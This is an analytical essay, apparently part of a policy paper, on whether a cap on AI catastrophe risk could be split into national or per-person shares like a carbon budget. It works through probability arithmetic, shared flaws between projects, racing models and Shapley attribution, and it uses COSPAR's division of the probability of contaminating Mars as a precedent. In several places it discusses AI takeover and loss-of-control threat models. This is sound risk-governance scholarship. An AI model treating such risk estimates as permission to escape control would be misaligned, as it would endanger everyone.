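Climate harm mostly increases gradually. If people exceed the carbon budget by 10 billion tonnes, the planet warms by about another 0.0045°C. That does some damage, but the harm doesn't jump suddenly at 1.5°C. The world will probably pass 1.5°C, and people will still be alive to dispute who used too much. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that even the most ambitious scenarios now reach a peak of around 1.7°C, at 50 percent likelihood.

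They may also be able to undo part of the excess. Some scenarios bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, but they rely on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Forster and colleagues think that removing a tonne roughly cancels the warming from emitting one if the excess is small, but warn that this works less well if the excess is large. Removal on that scale is also a long way off. The Global Carbon Project calculates that, excluding conventional methods such as planting forests, a year of carbon removal now offsets less than thirty minutes of fossil emissions.

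Extinction does not come in degrees, as climate harm generally does. Its probability can be a little higher or lower, but people either survive or they don't. This difference in kind applies only to extinction, because other AI catastrophes can be better or worse. One example would be a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity with a virus designed by an AI system. Some climate harms are also close to all-or-nothing for the people they affect, such as a Tuvaluan whose whole island is under water.

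The difference matters because people usually enforce a fair share after someone has exceeded it. Countries that overused the carbon sink could receive smaller allowances or pay some of the costs, but neither remedy works for extinction. If a developer exceeds its risk share, either nothing goes wrong and there is no damage to pay for, or everyone dies and nobody is left to compensate. A government could still fine the developer for the risk itself, or shut the project down, but it would have to act on an estimate of the danger before knowing the outcome.

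Such an estimate would be hard to correct. Each year scientists can compare the warming they predicted with the warming they measured, and adjust the carbon budget. Nobody can measure extinction risk directly, because a year in which AI didn't kill everyone looks much the same whether the chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Accidents and near misses would give some evidence, but far less than a temperature record does.

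Compensation raises a similar problem, because extinction would leave nobody to claim it. People whose homes flood because of climate change can build walls or move, and a court or government can make emitters pay them. Some climate losses cannot be repaired, such as the death of a child in a heatwave, and the survival of others makes no difference to the person who dies. But surviving relatives and neighbours can still demand something from those responsible.

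The best reply is that people could receive compensation in advance for bearing the risk. Employers sometimes pay more for dangerous work, and a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a yearly sum. The farmer in Malawi would then get something in return, but the payment wouldn't make the risk acceptable to her if she would rather be safe than have the money. The difference therefore remains large, though not absolute.

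### Who needs the permission

Everyone needs to emit some carbon because, as Torpman points out, growing food and transporting water cause emissions. A carbon limit of zero, imposed tomorrow, would kill a great many people, so governments have to decide how to divide the permissions to emit.

Nobody needs to impose a risk of AI catastrophe to survive. No one starves or freezes because a company postpones training a more powerful model. A limit of zero might be costly and hard to enforce, but people could live without imposing this risk, as they did until recently.

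A person with an incurable cancer needs a treatment, and one might object that she therefore needs advanced AI, because it could find a treatment that human researchers would miss. The objection is serious, but if a safer system or an ordinary laboratory could provide the treatment, she would have no reason to insist on the dangerous route. Even if only a dangerous system could find it, her own tiny risk share would not help her, because she would need someone with a laboratory to succeed.

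Poorer countries have a similar interest. Blomquist and colleagues worry that safety requirements could hold back the use of AI to reduce poverty, and they point out that a few countries develop the most advanced systems while others mainly use them. The farmer in Malawi might come to depend on AI for crop forecasts or medical advice. She would then need access to useful systems, and a limit that raised their price could hurt her, but she still wouldn't need to endanger anyone.

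Defenders of risk shares can reply with Caney's point that nobody wants emissions for their own sake either. But most people still can't get enough heat, food and transport without causing emissions, whereas many useful AI systems create no serious risk of catastrophe. If it turned out that only systems that might kill everyone could produce the medicines and forecasts, AI would look more like carbon, and the difference between them might become one of degree rather than kind.

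This difference weakens the parallel with carbon budgets more than any other. Since people have to emit, a carbon limit above zero needs little defence, and the debate can move on to how to divide it. Supporters of an AI risk limit above zero would first have to show that the benefits are worth the danger to the people who face it. In the silver example, they were worth it at 2,000 coins a hole but not at 500. Dividing the risk equally can't justify allowing it, because the question of shares arises only after someone has decided to allow some risk.

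### Equal exposure

People are very unequally exposed to climate change. Rising seas may cover Tuvalu but not Switzerland, and a farmer without irrigation loses more in a drought than a software engineer does. These inequalities are among poor countries' main complaints, and they are a reason to favour the worst-affected countries when dividing permits or money.

Exposure to human extinction, by contrast, is already equal, because nobody can buy a smaller chance of dying in an event that by definition kills everyone. People may still lose different amounts, since a child loses more years of life than her grandmother. And the rich might do better in a catastrophe that some people survived, for example by flying to a remote island during a pandemic.

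Moving risk shares between countries wouldn't change this. If India gave its whole share of the invented limit to the United States, and American companies used all of it, every Indian would face the same chance of extinction as before. India would lose the chance to run its own risky projects and any money it could have earned from its share. Only lowering the total, or leaving part of it unused, would make anyone safer.

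Equal permission to impose risk still has some value, because it prevents a few people from collecting all the gains while everyone faces the danger. If one villager drills all 100 holes, she makes 50,000 coins and her neighbours get nothing for the risk. With equal shares, each of them gets some silver. But the villagers could also spread the gains by letting the best driller do all the work and dividing what she finds. Money is a poorer substitute for a carbon share when its holder has no other way to cook or keep warm.

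The comparison below treats the AI harm as extinction.

| Question | Carbon emissions | AI risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm reach people who didn't cause it? | Yes | Yes | None |
| Does nature absorb part of it? | Yes, more than half in 2025 | No | Kind |
| What makes the permission scarce? | A limit on warming | A limit on risk | Degree |
| Does the harm come in degrees? | Mostly | No | Kind |
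| Can people adapt or receive compensation afterwards? | Often, in part | No | Kind, though payment in advance is possible |
| Does everyone need the activity to live? | Yes, for now | No | Kind, for now |
| Are people equally exposed? | No | Yes | Kind |

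## Whether a probability of catastrophe can be added up and divided

If one country emits 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and another emits 5 billion, together they have emitted 8 billion. A share of a carbon budget therefore has a definite size. Probabilities don't always add this way. Two tossed coins each have a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but the chance of at least one head is 75 percent. If two AI projects each carried a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be 75 percent if their failures were independent, 50 percent if they always failed together, and 100 percent if one failed exactly when the other didn't.

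To divide a risk limit, a regulator would have to know how the projects' failures are related, or find a rule that works without that knowledge.

### Independent projects

Two risks are independent if the failure of one project would tell us nothing about whether the other will fail. People then survive only if every project turns out to be safe, and the chance of that is the product of the separate chances. The total risk *P* from *n* projects with risks *p*₁ to *pₙ* is

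*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

The chance that at least one of two independent projects fails is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂. The subtracted term is the chance that both fail, which a plain sum would count twice, and it is tiny when the risks are small. If ten developers each create a risk of 1 in 100,000, the total is 9.99955 in 100,000, compared with a plain sum of 10 in 100,000. For practical purposes, they have used up the hypothetical annual limit of 1 in 10,000, and nobody else may start a risky project that year.

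Simple addition doesn't work for large risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts gave every kind more than a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and five kinds more than 10 percent. Those figures add up to at least 145 percent, which can't be a probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 78 percent if the risks were independent, but could be little more than 10 percent if they all had the same cause.

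Large independent risks can still be added if they are expressed as hazards instead of probabilities. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Hazard and probability are almost equal for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but a 50 percent risk is a hazard of about 0.693. Two such risks add up to a hazard of about 1.386, or a probability of 75 percent. Hazards from independent projects add exactly, as tonnes of carbon do, so a regulator could divide a total hazard into shares.

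### A flaw that all the projects share

Suppose instead that all ten developers train their models with the same method, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being fatally flawed. All ten projects are safe if the method is sound, but any one of them is enough to cause the catastrophe if it is flawed. The first developer to use the method therefore takes up a tenth of the limit, and the other nine add no further risk. The flaw is a common cause, a single fact that would make several projects fail together.

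Real projects probably share some dangers and not others. If *c* is the chance of a shared flaw, and *a*₁ to *aₙ* are the chances that each project fails for a reason of its own, then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *aₙ*),

or about *c* + *a*₁ + … + *aₙ* when the risks are small. The table gives the total for ten developers who would each create a risk of 1 in 100,000 if they worked alone.

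| Source of each developer's risk | Total risk | Part of the limit used |
|---|---|---|
| All its own | 10 in 100,000 | 100% |
| Half its own, half shared | 5.5 in 100,000 | 55% |
| One tenth its own, the rest shared | 1.9 in 100,000 | 19% |
| All shared | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |

An assessor who examined each company separately would write down the same ten numbers in every row.

Under the plan for a monthly cap on each company's risk, the total risk depends on whether the companies' risks are independent. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supposes that regulation could reduce the total chance of an AI takeover to around 40 percent. Over 18 months, three companies at 1 percent a month each would create a total risk of about 42 percent if their risks were independent, but 16.5 percent if all the danger came from one shared flaw.

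Within a single project, however, flaws shared by several safeguards increase the risk. Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will work if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven ways they can fail, and points out that layers which all fail under the same conditions give no extra protection. Three safeguards that each fail once in a hundred cases let through one danger in a million if they fail independently, but one in a hundred if they always fail together. Shared flaws can therefore make the total risk from ten projects lower than the sum of their separate risks, while making each project far more dangerous than its developer believes.

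A regulator who doesn't know how the projects are related can still add up their risks, because the chance that at least one project fails is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. If the risk shares add up to the limit and everyone stays within their share, the total risk stays within the limit. But the regulator may forbid projects that would add no danger, as it would with an eleventh developer using the shared method.

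That seems an acceptable compromise for capping extinction risk, and it does much to make risk shares possible. *CENTRY* takes a similarly practical approach to the three parts of its risk budget. It describes their sum as a working allocation and doesn't claim that the parts are causally independent.

Plain addition can still miss dangers that no project creates alone. Two countries might each use an AI system to detect missile attacks. Each system could work well in tests but treat the other's alerts as signs of an attack, so that together they have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a nuclear war. Assessors who examined each system separately would find no risk to add. *CENTRY* allows for extra terms to cover interactions among AI systems, but someone would still have to decide whose share those terms count against.

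### Racing

Developers can also make each other more dangerous by competing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models companies that race for a commercial prize and choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In the model, two companies each devote 11 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three companies, the share rises to 50 percent each and the probability to 75 percent. With four, they rise to 95 and 81 percent.

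These figures describe an illustrative scenario and don't estimate the real danger. The model assumes that at any given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same however many companies there are. The extra 22 percentage points from adding a third company therefore come entirely from competition making everyone work faster.

With the hazard divided equally among the companies, each of the original two creates a risk of about 31 percent before the third arrives and about 37 percent afterwards. If a regulator counts the increase against the original two, they will complain that they sped up only because of the newcomer. If the regulator counts it against the newcomer, the original two have an excuse for speeding up. Likewise, when one of three companies in the model almost stops its research, the others cut their spending from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from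 75 to 57 percent.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which there is only one risk to count. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human cognitive tasks, and the game ends when either of them does. The chance that the system is safe is

π = 1 − *e*^(−λτ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly the research pays off. If a certain amount of research would reduce the risk to 5 percent, half that time would leave it at 22 percent.

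Each player then compares deploying first with letting the other deploy. The winner gets most or all of the prize, but a catastrophe would harm both players equally, whoever deployed first, so that harm cancels out of the comparison. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't make either player more willing to wait, and they may deploy even when they expect a net loss. This depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. An enforced limit would be valuable because it could make that assumption false.

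Tan's model doesn't add up several developers' risks, because only one of them ever deploys. Similarly, in an older race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger depends only on the leading developer's safety level, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. The loser of such a race would have used none of its risk share, even if its rival had skipped years of safety research to beat it.

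Regulators could still add up the risks of companies racing each other if they estimated each company's risk given how its rivals were behaving. But they would have to revise every estimate whenever someone joined the race or sped up. A developer within its share in January might exceed it by June because of a decision in another country. Carbon shares don't have this problem, since one country's emissions don't add tonnes to another's.

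### How much each project adds

Even if everyone agrees on the total risk, there may be no single correct way to attribute it to individual projects. The two independent projects that each carry a 50 percent risk together create a 75 percent risk. Whichever starts first adds 50 percentage points, and the other adds only 25, because half of its failures would happen in cases where the first project also causes a catastrophe. The first project therefore uses up twice as much of the limit as the second, even though the two are identical.

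Asking how much the risk would fall if each project stopped doesn't help divide it. Stopping either project would lower the total from 75% to 50%, so each developer could claim responsibility for only 25 points, leaving another 25 assigned to neither. With the shared flaw, each of the ten developers could truthfully say that stopping its own project would change nothing.

The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging how much each project adds to the risk across all possible orders. Each of the two projects adds 50 points in one order and 25 in the other, so each gets 37.5. With ten developers and one shared flaw, each developer adds the whole risk in the tenth of orders where it comes first and nothing in the rest, so each gets 1 in a million. The values add up to the total risk, and projects that make the same difference get the same amount.

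*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses this kind of average to compare two reasons why companies race. They compete for a prize, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. The paper measures how much of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule is due to the competition. Removing competition closes 91 percent of the gap if it is done first and 39 percent if it is done second, for an average of 65 percent. The average falls to 44 percent when the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, so the share attributed to competition depends on the size of the danger as well as the order.

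Courts face a similar problem when several people cause one injury. Under the "but-for" test, a person is liable only for harm that would not have happened without her. In *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers*, Lando and Schweizer (2021) show that this test can leave everyone careless, because each person expects the others' carelessness to cause the harm anyway, and that dividing the damage by the Shapley value can remove this incentive. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the same method to injuries that had more causes than were needed, as with the ten developers who share the same flaw.

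The Shapley value gives every order equal weight, but some developers may deserve more of the blame, for example if one company invented the flawed method and hid its doubts while the other nine copied it in good faith. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, distinguish dividing damage by causation from dividing it by misconduct, and show how a weighted Shapley value can account for both. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016), they argue that the weighted value matches the two steps American tort law recommends, dividing first by causation and then by responsibility. But the formula doesn't supply the weights, so someone has to decide how much worse it is to hide a doubt than to copy a method without checking it.

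For ten projects, the calculation also requires estimates of the risk from 1,023 different combinations. To make them, a regulator would need to know how fast each company would have moved without some of its rivals. The result also depends on what counts as one project. Three companies with a shared flaw would each account for a third of the risk. If two of them merged, the new company would account for half instead of two thirds, even though the total risk would be the same.

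These difficulties mostly disappear when the risks are small and independent. If ten developers each impose a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, the last to start adds 0.99991 in 100,000 to the total probability, so the order in which they start hardly matters.

### One model after another

Risks also accumulate over time. Häggström's warning about accepting a 2 percent chance of extinction for each new model is an application of the formula for independent risks. After 35 releases, the total is

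1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51 percent.

Limiting the combined risk from all 35 releases to 2 percent would allow each a risk of only about 1 in 1,730. The 51 percent figure, however, depends on the releases being independent.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares a race among several powers to "global Russian roulette", and the game shows how much independence matters. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, six pulls of the trigger will fire it with a probability of 67 percent if the players spin the cylinder each time. If they never spin it, the gun is certain to fire. If someone has either loaded every chamber or left them all empty, only the first pull is dangerous, because if the gun doesn't fire then, every later pull is safe.

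AI releases would resemble that last gun if all the danger came from one fact about how companies train their models, and if every model were equally capable. Surviving the first release would then show that the rest were safe. But developers keep making their models more capable, and a flaw that is harmless in a weak system might be fatal in a stronger one. Thirty-four safe releases would be some evidence that the thirty-fifth will be safe, but much weaker evidence than thirty-four safe flights are about the next flight of the same aircraft.

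Counting releases may be the wrong way to measure the danger. Gan separates the hazard of using a system, which grows with each month of use, from the hazard of moving to a more capable one, which grows with the size of the advance. Making the same advance in 35 small releases instead of five large ones doesn't multiply its danger by seven. A limit on each release would encourage companies to make fewer, larger advances, so it would be better to limit the total over a period, as a carbon budget does.

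### Projects too large for a share

A country short of carbon permits can burn less coal, but someone with too small a risk share may have no equivalent option, because half a training run doesn't necessarily create half the risk. It might produce a harmless model, or nothing useful at all.

A project with a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year would use two and a half times the US share of the invented limit (about 1 in 250,000), but only a little over half of India's (about 1 in 56,000). For individuals to cover it, 820 million people, a tenth of the world's population, would have to pool their shares. Only India and China have that many people; the United States and the European Union together have slightly fewer.

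The United States could buy shares from other countries, or save its own for two and a half years before running the project. Saving shares would keep the long-run total the same but allow more danger in some years than in others. Countries could also hold a lottery in which a country's chance of winning permission for a whole project depended on its population. Any of these would make equal shares usable, though the projects would be concentrated in a few places.

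A country's permission to host AI developers would also depend partly on how the regulator counts shared risk. If ten developers share one flaw and the regulator assigns each of them the full risk of 1 in 100,000, the United States can't host any of them. If the regulator uses the Shapley value, each accounts for 1 in a million and the United States can host four, though the danger to the world is the same. Since nobody can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 250,000, each government would also have good reason to argue for the estimate that suited it.

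### Which AI risks come nearest to being divisible

The best candidate for division is the risk of running an existing system with flaws that no other system shares. Suppose that an AI system controls a laboratory and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of releasing a dangerous virus because of such a flaw. The risk is small, it doesn't depend on how fast rivals are working, and the operator can reduce it by using the system less. An American company could run the system for almost five months of the year within its country's share. Space scientists once divided up a similar risk, the probability that separate spacecraft would carry microbes to Mars.

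The risk from misuse is harder to divide. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can try several companies' models and use the one with the weakest safeguards. If one model will help him, a second model that would also help adds little risk. The total risk comes closer to a simple sum when different models would help different people, for example because each is available in only one country.

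*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI creates several independent catastrophic risks, and that making systems pursue the right goals would remove only one of them. The others include misuse and accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up to a catastrophe. Carbon dioxide also does harm by building up, but a tonne from one source has much the same effect as a tonne from another. If several AI systems gradually weakened elections, banks and power grids, the damage from each might depend on what the others had already done, and there would be no obvious unit for dividing it.

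The risk of losing control of a much more capable system, which several companies are racing to build by similar methods, is the hardest to divide into equal shares. It is also the danger that Häggström and the AI Futures Project worry about most. If the companies' systems share a flaw, adding up their separate risks could greatly overstate the total, while racing could make earlier estimates far too low. The most dangerous step might also be a single training run that no country could carry out in part. A regulator could still cap the risk by adding up cautious estimates, but the shares would be rough administrative allowances, much less exact than a tonne of carbon dioxide.

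## A precedent: dividing the probability of contaminating Mars among states

In the 1960s, space scientists worried that spacecraft would carry bacteria from Earth to Mars and ruin the search for life there. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, set a maximum probability of contamination and divided it among the countries that launched spacecraft.

### How one spacecraft could spoil Mars for everyone

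Bacteria were the main worry because they tolerate extreme conditions and a single cell can multiply. In *Planetary Quarantine*, a chapter written at NASA, Hall explains that bacteria from Earth might spread across a planet, confuse every later study, and hide or destroy any native life. In *Contamination of Mars*, Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) imagined one bacterium on Mars that divided only once a month. If nothing else limited its growth, Martian soil would hold about as many microbes as Earth's in less than ten years. After 100 doublings, or a little over eight years, it would have about 10³⁰ descendants.

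A contaminated Mars would be a public bad. It would spoil the search for Martian life by Soviet, American and Indian biologists alike, whichever country's spacecraft had carried the bacteria, and nobody could clean the planet afterwards. Hall called the chance to study the planets in their original state a "once-in-forever opportunity".

NASA at first tried to kill every organism on its spacecraft. It gave up because even hospital sterilization methods leave some alive and harsher treatment could wreck the equipment, according to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2011). Limiting the probability of contamination to zero would have meant never landing on Mars, so the scientists had to choose a higher limit.

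### Limits for spacecraft and for planets

A COSPAR study group met in Florence in May 1964 and recommended two limits. The chance that a lander carried even one live organism should be below 1 in 10,000. An unsterilised spacecraft meant to fly past or orbit a planet should have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. Sagan, who belonged to the group, reports that each member present gave a best estimate of every quantity in the calculation. The only Soviet member was ill and missed the meeting, though Soviet representatives sat on the council that approved the result.

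Limiting the risk from each spacecraft doesn't limit the total risk, which grows with the number of spacecraft. The calculation came from earlier work by Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman, who had assumed 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters. If each flyby or orbiter had a 3 in 100,000 chance of accidental impact, 30 of them would have about a 9 in 10,000 chance of at least one impact, and 300 would have about a 9 in 1,000 chance. The AI Futures Project's monthly cap for each AI company doesn't limit the total risk either.

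A COSPAR panel therefore recommended limiting the total probability in 1966. According to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), COSPAR agreed in 1969 that the probability of contaminating a planet should be no more than 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of biological exploration, which it expected to end in 1988. The limit of 1 in 10,000 for landers applied to the probability of having a live organism aboard, so the 1969 figure did not loosen it tenfold. An organism aboard a lander might die on the way, stay trapped inside the spacecraft or fail to grow.

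Scientists largely chose the total, which reflected how much they cared about an uncontaminated Mars. Sagan and Coleman had wanted a 99.9 percent chance of completing a long series of experiments before anyone contaminated the planet, which left a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating it first. *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology* (Sterns, 1999) argues that science can't settle how much risk is acceptable when the facts are uncertain, and that the choice is political.

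### The national shares

COSPAR divided the 1 in 1,000 as follows. The last column gives rough population figures for 1967.

| Holder | Permitted probability | Part of the total | Part of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.4 in 10,000 | 44% | about 6% |
| Soviet Union | 4.4 in 10,000 | 44% | about 7% |
| All other countries together | 1.2 in 10,000 | 12% | about 87% |

NASA's history lists these fractions but doesn't explain them, and neither do the lawyers and scientists who later described the scheme. The most likely explanation, though it is a guess, is that COSPAR gave most of the probability to the two countries that were going to launch most of the spacecraft, and gave them equal amounts to keep both content.

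COSPAR's division looks much more like grandfathering, and it was certainly not by population. An equal per-capita rule would have given India, which had no spacecraft to send to Mars, about 15 in 100,000, and the United States only about 6 in 100,000. So the case shows that states can divide a probability, but it doesn't support dividing one equally among people.

Each country then divided its share among its missions. At NASA, a planetary quarantine officer set each mission's share according to its type and the number of similar missions expected. Hall writes that the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters, because accurate steering was often enough to keep them within their limits, whereas landers needed expensive decontamination.

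The officer could also revise the allowances. The two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, first received 7.2 in 100,000 each, or 1.44 in 10,000 together. After several successful Mariner missions to Mars, NASA raised the pair's allowance to 2 in 10,000, apparently because the Mariners no longer needed everything it had set aside for them. The two Vikings then had 45 percent of the American share, more than three times what the whole country would have received under a per-capita rule.

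COSPAR also asked launching countries for information about their missions, and Exotech Systems, a NASA contractor, kept a contamination log for the United States. No comparable record exists of how much risk each AI project has used up.

### An estimate that varied ten-billion-fold

To check whether a mission was within its allowance, NASA estimated the probability of contamination by multiplying several quantities:

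*P*(contamination) ≈ *N* × *R* × *P*(survival) × *P*(impact) × *P*(release) × *P*(growth).

Here *N* is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and *R* is the fraction that survives sterilisation. The other terms are the chances that an organism survives the journey, that the spacecraft hits the planet, that the organism gets out of the spacecraft, and that it grows and spreads. Since policy fixed the overall probability, a lower estimate for any term let engineers be less careful about the others.

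Some of these quantities were hard to measure. A capsule like Viking's might carry anywhere from 100,000 to a billion organisms. The chance of growth was far more uncertain, because nobody knew whether Mars had any liquid water that bacteria could reach. The National Research Council reports that estimates of this chance made between 1964 and 1978 varied by as much as a factor of ten billion.

In 1970 an American scientific board recommended assuming a 1 in 10,000 chance that a microbe reaching Mars would grow. With that growth estimate, a lander allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars could release an average of one live organism. In 1978 the board put the chance of growth below 1 in 10 billion for the surface away from the polar caps, which would allow the same lander to release a million. The board gave the figure "reluctantly", because COSPAR's rules required a number. No Mars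 mission flew under the 1978 figures, but Sterns notes that the board's new values for Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune ended any need to decontaminate spacecraft going there.

This uncertainty made the national shares much less important than they appear. A country could have released twice as many organisms if it had persuaded COSPAR to double its share, but a million times as many if it had persuaded COSPAR to accept the lower growth estimate. Countries with risk shares for AI would have a similar reason to argue about the estimates.

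### The thumbtack

The formula also wrongly treated organisms as independent, so a thousand of them were a thousand times as dangerous as one. Harrison and North (1973) explained in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* that scientists were unsure whether a bacterium would survive on Mars largely because they were unsure what Mars was like. If the first 999 bacteria died, that would be evidence that Mars was hostile, so the last one would probably die too.

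They explained the point with a thumbtack that can land in two positions, called "heads" and "tails". Three people each think the chance of heads on a single toss is one-half, but for different reasons.

- One has tossed this tack for months and knows that it lands heads half the time. For her, the chance of ten heads in ten tosses is 1 in 1,024.
- Another has heard that the tack always lands the same way, but not which way. For him, the chance of ten heads is still one-half.
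- The last knows nothing about the tack and considers every long-run proportion of heads equally likely. For her, the chance of ten heads is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

They give the same probability of heads on one toss, but their probabilities of ten heads in ten tosses can differ by a factor of up to 512. On Mars, heads corresponds to the death of one bacterium, and ten heads to the death of all ten. NASA assumed that the deaths were independent, so it usually underestimated the chance that every bacterium would die and overestimated the risk of contamination.

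Harrison and North also considered an extreme case in which Mars is either so hospitable that any bacterium would thrive or so hostile that none could. Suppose the chance that it is hospitable is 1 in 10,000. Releasing one bacterium then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the planet, and releasing a thousand has the same chance. If each bacterium instead had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, the chance for a thousand would be almost 10 percent. Harrison and North thought the truth lay between these extremes.

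If each bacterium's chance of surviving is independent of the others', cutting the number released from 1,000 to 10 makes contamination about a hundred times less likely. In the extreme case, where survival depends only on whether Mars is hospitable, the same cut makes no difference. A single bacterium would be enough to contaminate a hospitable Mars, so the risk falls only if none are released.

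The assumption can also understate the danger. A crash landing might release many more bacteria than a soft one, and might happen far from the planned site, perhaps near the poles, where scientists thought water was most likely. The missions that released the most bacteria might therefore also be the ones whose bacteria were most likely to grow.

Harrison and North's reasoning about a single mission also applies to national shares, because American and Soviet spacecraft were going to the same planet. If Mars had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hospitable to every bacterium from Earth, and every lander released some, the first landing would use up COSPAR's whole limit and later ones would add no further risk. The risk from the ten AI developers who share one flawed method works the same way.

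Harrison and North also questioned the numbers because most people have no feeling for chances as small as one in a million. The chance of being dealt a royal flush in poker is about 1.5 in a million, so a scientist who puts some event at 1 in a million should prefer to bet on the royal flush. They doubted that he would if asked directly. They recommended breaking a rare event into steps with more familiar probabilities, such as whether the spacecraft lands off course and whether there is water where it lands.

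Perhaps COSPAR wanted only an agreed formula for comparing missions and never needed a true probability. Harrison and North accepted that the existing rules would be adequate for that purpose, but said that the result would be one possible index of danger, important only because countries had agreed to use it. AI risk shares could work the same way. Countries might find such an index useful for bargaining, but staying within its limit wouldn't guarantee that the real risk was low.

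### One careful country and one careless one

American scientists suspected that the Soviet probe Zond 2 might have hit Mars, and they knew little about how Soviet engineers sterilised spacecraft. Murray, Davies and Eckman argued in *Planetary Contamination II* (1967) that no amount of American caution could lower the risk below what the Soviet Union had already created. They wanted the American contribution to the risk to be a fixed fraction of the Soviet one, which would let the United States save money and time on sterilisation.

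Under their proposal, the United States would have been allowed a higher probability of contaminating Mars if the Soviet Union had been more careless. The marginal-risk clauses in some AI companies' policies are based on the same reasoning.

Sagan and colleagues replied by comparing Mars to a dry forest. If the person in front of you throws a lighted match into it, you still may not throw in a handful, because his might go out and yours might not. They added that quarantine was meant to prevent even one bacterium from taking hold, not to admit a certain number as "an immigration policy" would.

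Who was right depends partly on the size of the Soviet risk. If the Soviet Union had created a 1 percent risk and careless American missions would independently have added another 1 percent, American caution would have halved the total. If the Soviet risk had been 90 percent, the same caution would have lowered the total by only a tenth of a percentage point. Sagan and colleagues accepted that probable Soviet contamination would make American precautions less valuable, but thought this justified only a small change in policy.

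It also depends on whether the risks had a common cause. If Soviet bacteria had already reached Mars alive, and either all bacteria could grow there or none could, American bacteria would make no difference. But nobody knew whether any had survived the trip. American landers would also be sent to the warmest and wettest places, whereas Zond 2, if it hit Mars at all, had probably landed somewhere ordinary.

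Sagan and colleagues had the better case, mainly because Murray and colleagues treated Soviet practice as fixed. American caution might have encouraged Soviet caution, and Sagan and colleagues suggested sending the Soviet Union batteries that could survive sterilisation. But Murray and colleagues identified a weakness in any system of shares. If one country greatly exceeds its share, the others can lose what the limit was supposed to protect even if they stay within theirs.

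### Giving up the total

In 1982 NASA proposed replacing the probability limits with a simpler system, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984. The new system sorted missions into categories by where they were going and what they would do there. It dropped the overall limit and the national shares of it, though some missions still had to limit their own chance of an accidental impact.

In the 1990s, COSPAR added rules that allowed a Mars lander that wasn't looking for life to carry up to about 300,000 heat-resistant bacterial spores. A lander that was looking for life had to meet the standard of the sterilised Viking landers, equivalent to about 30 spores on its surfaces.

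Engineers can estimate the number of spores on a spacecraft by taking samples, which makes the newer rules much easier to apply. But a limit on spores still depends on an assumption about how likely they are to grow, as the National Research Council points out. It also doesn't cap the total across missions, so ten landers can together carry ten times as many spores as one. Tennen, in *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*, complains that the rules became looser with little new evidence from Mars, and that spacecraft lost there may have crashed in the places that most needed protection.

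An AI regulator could likewise require certain safeguards for each type of model instead of setting a limit on the total probability of catastrophe. That might be sensible, but it would leave no total to divide into shares.

### A Soviet proposal for a veto

While scientists were working out probabilities, diplomats were considering another way to stop one country from spoiling space for the others. In 1962 the Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration to the United Nations. It would have allowed any measure that might hinder other countries' peaceful exploration or use of space "only after prior discussion of and agreement upon" it by the countries concerned. Tennen observes that this would have let a state block another's project by withholding its agreement.

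The proposed veto was narrower than the unanimity rule because it belonged to states rather than individuals, and only to the "countries concerned", a phrase that might have excluded a country with no plans for space.

The declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1963 required consultation instead of agreement. A state with reason to believe that its planned activity could harmfully interfere with other states' peaceful exploration must consult before going ahead. Another state that expects such interference may request a consultation. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept these rules for the states that joined it and added a duty to avoid harmful contamination of the Moon and planets.

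Suppose the Soviet Union planned to land a poorly sterilised spacecraft on Mars and the United States objected. Under the 1962 draft, the landing would have needed American agreement. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union would have to consult if it had reason to expect harmful interference, but it could still launch after hearing the objections. If the Soviet Union saw no such danger, the United States could ask for talks, but the consultation rule wouldn't require the Soviet Union to delay the launch for them.

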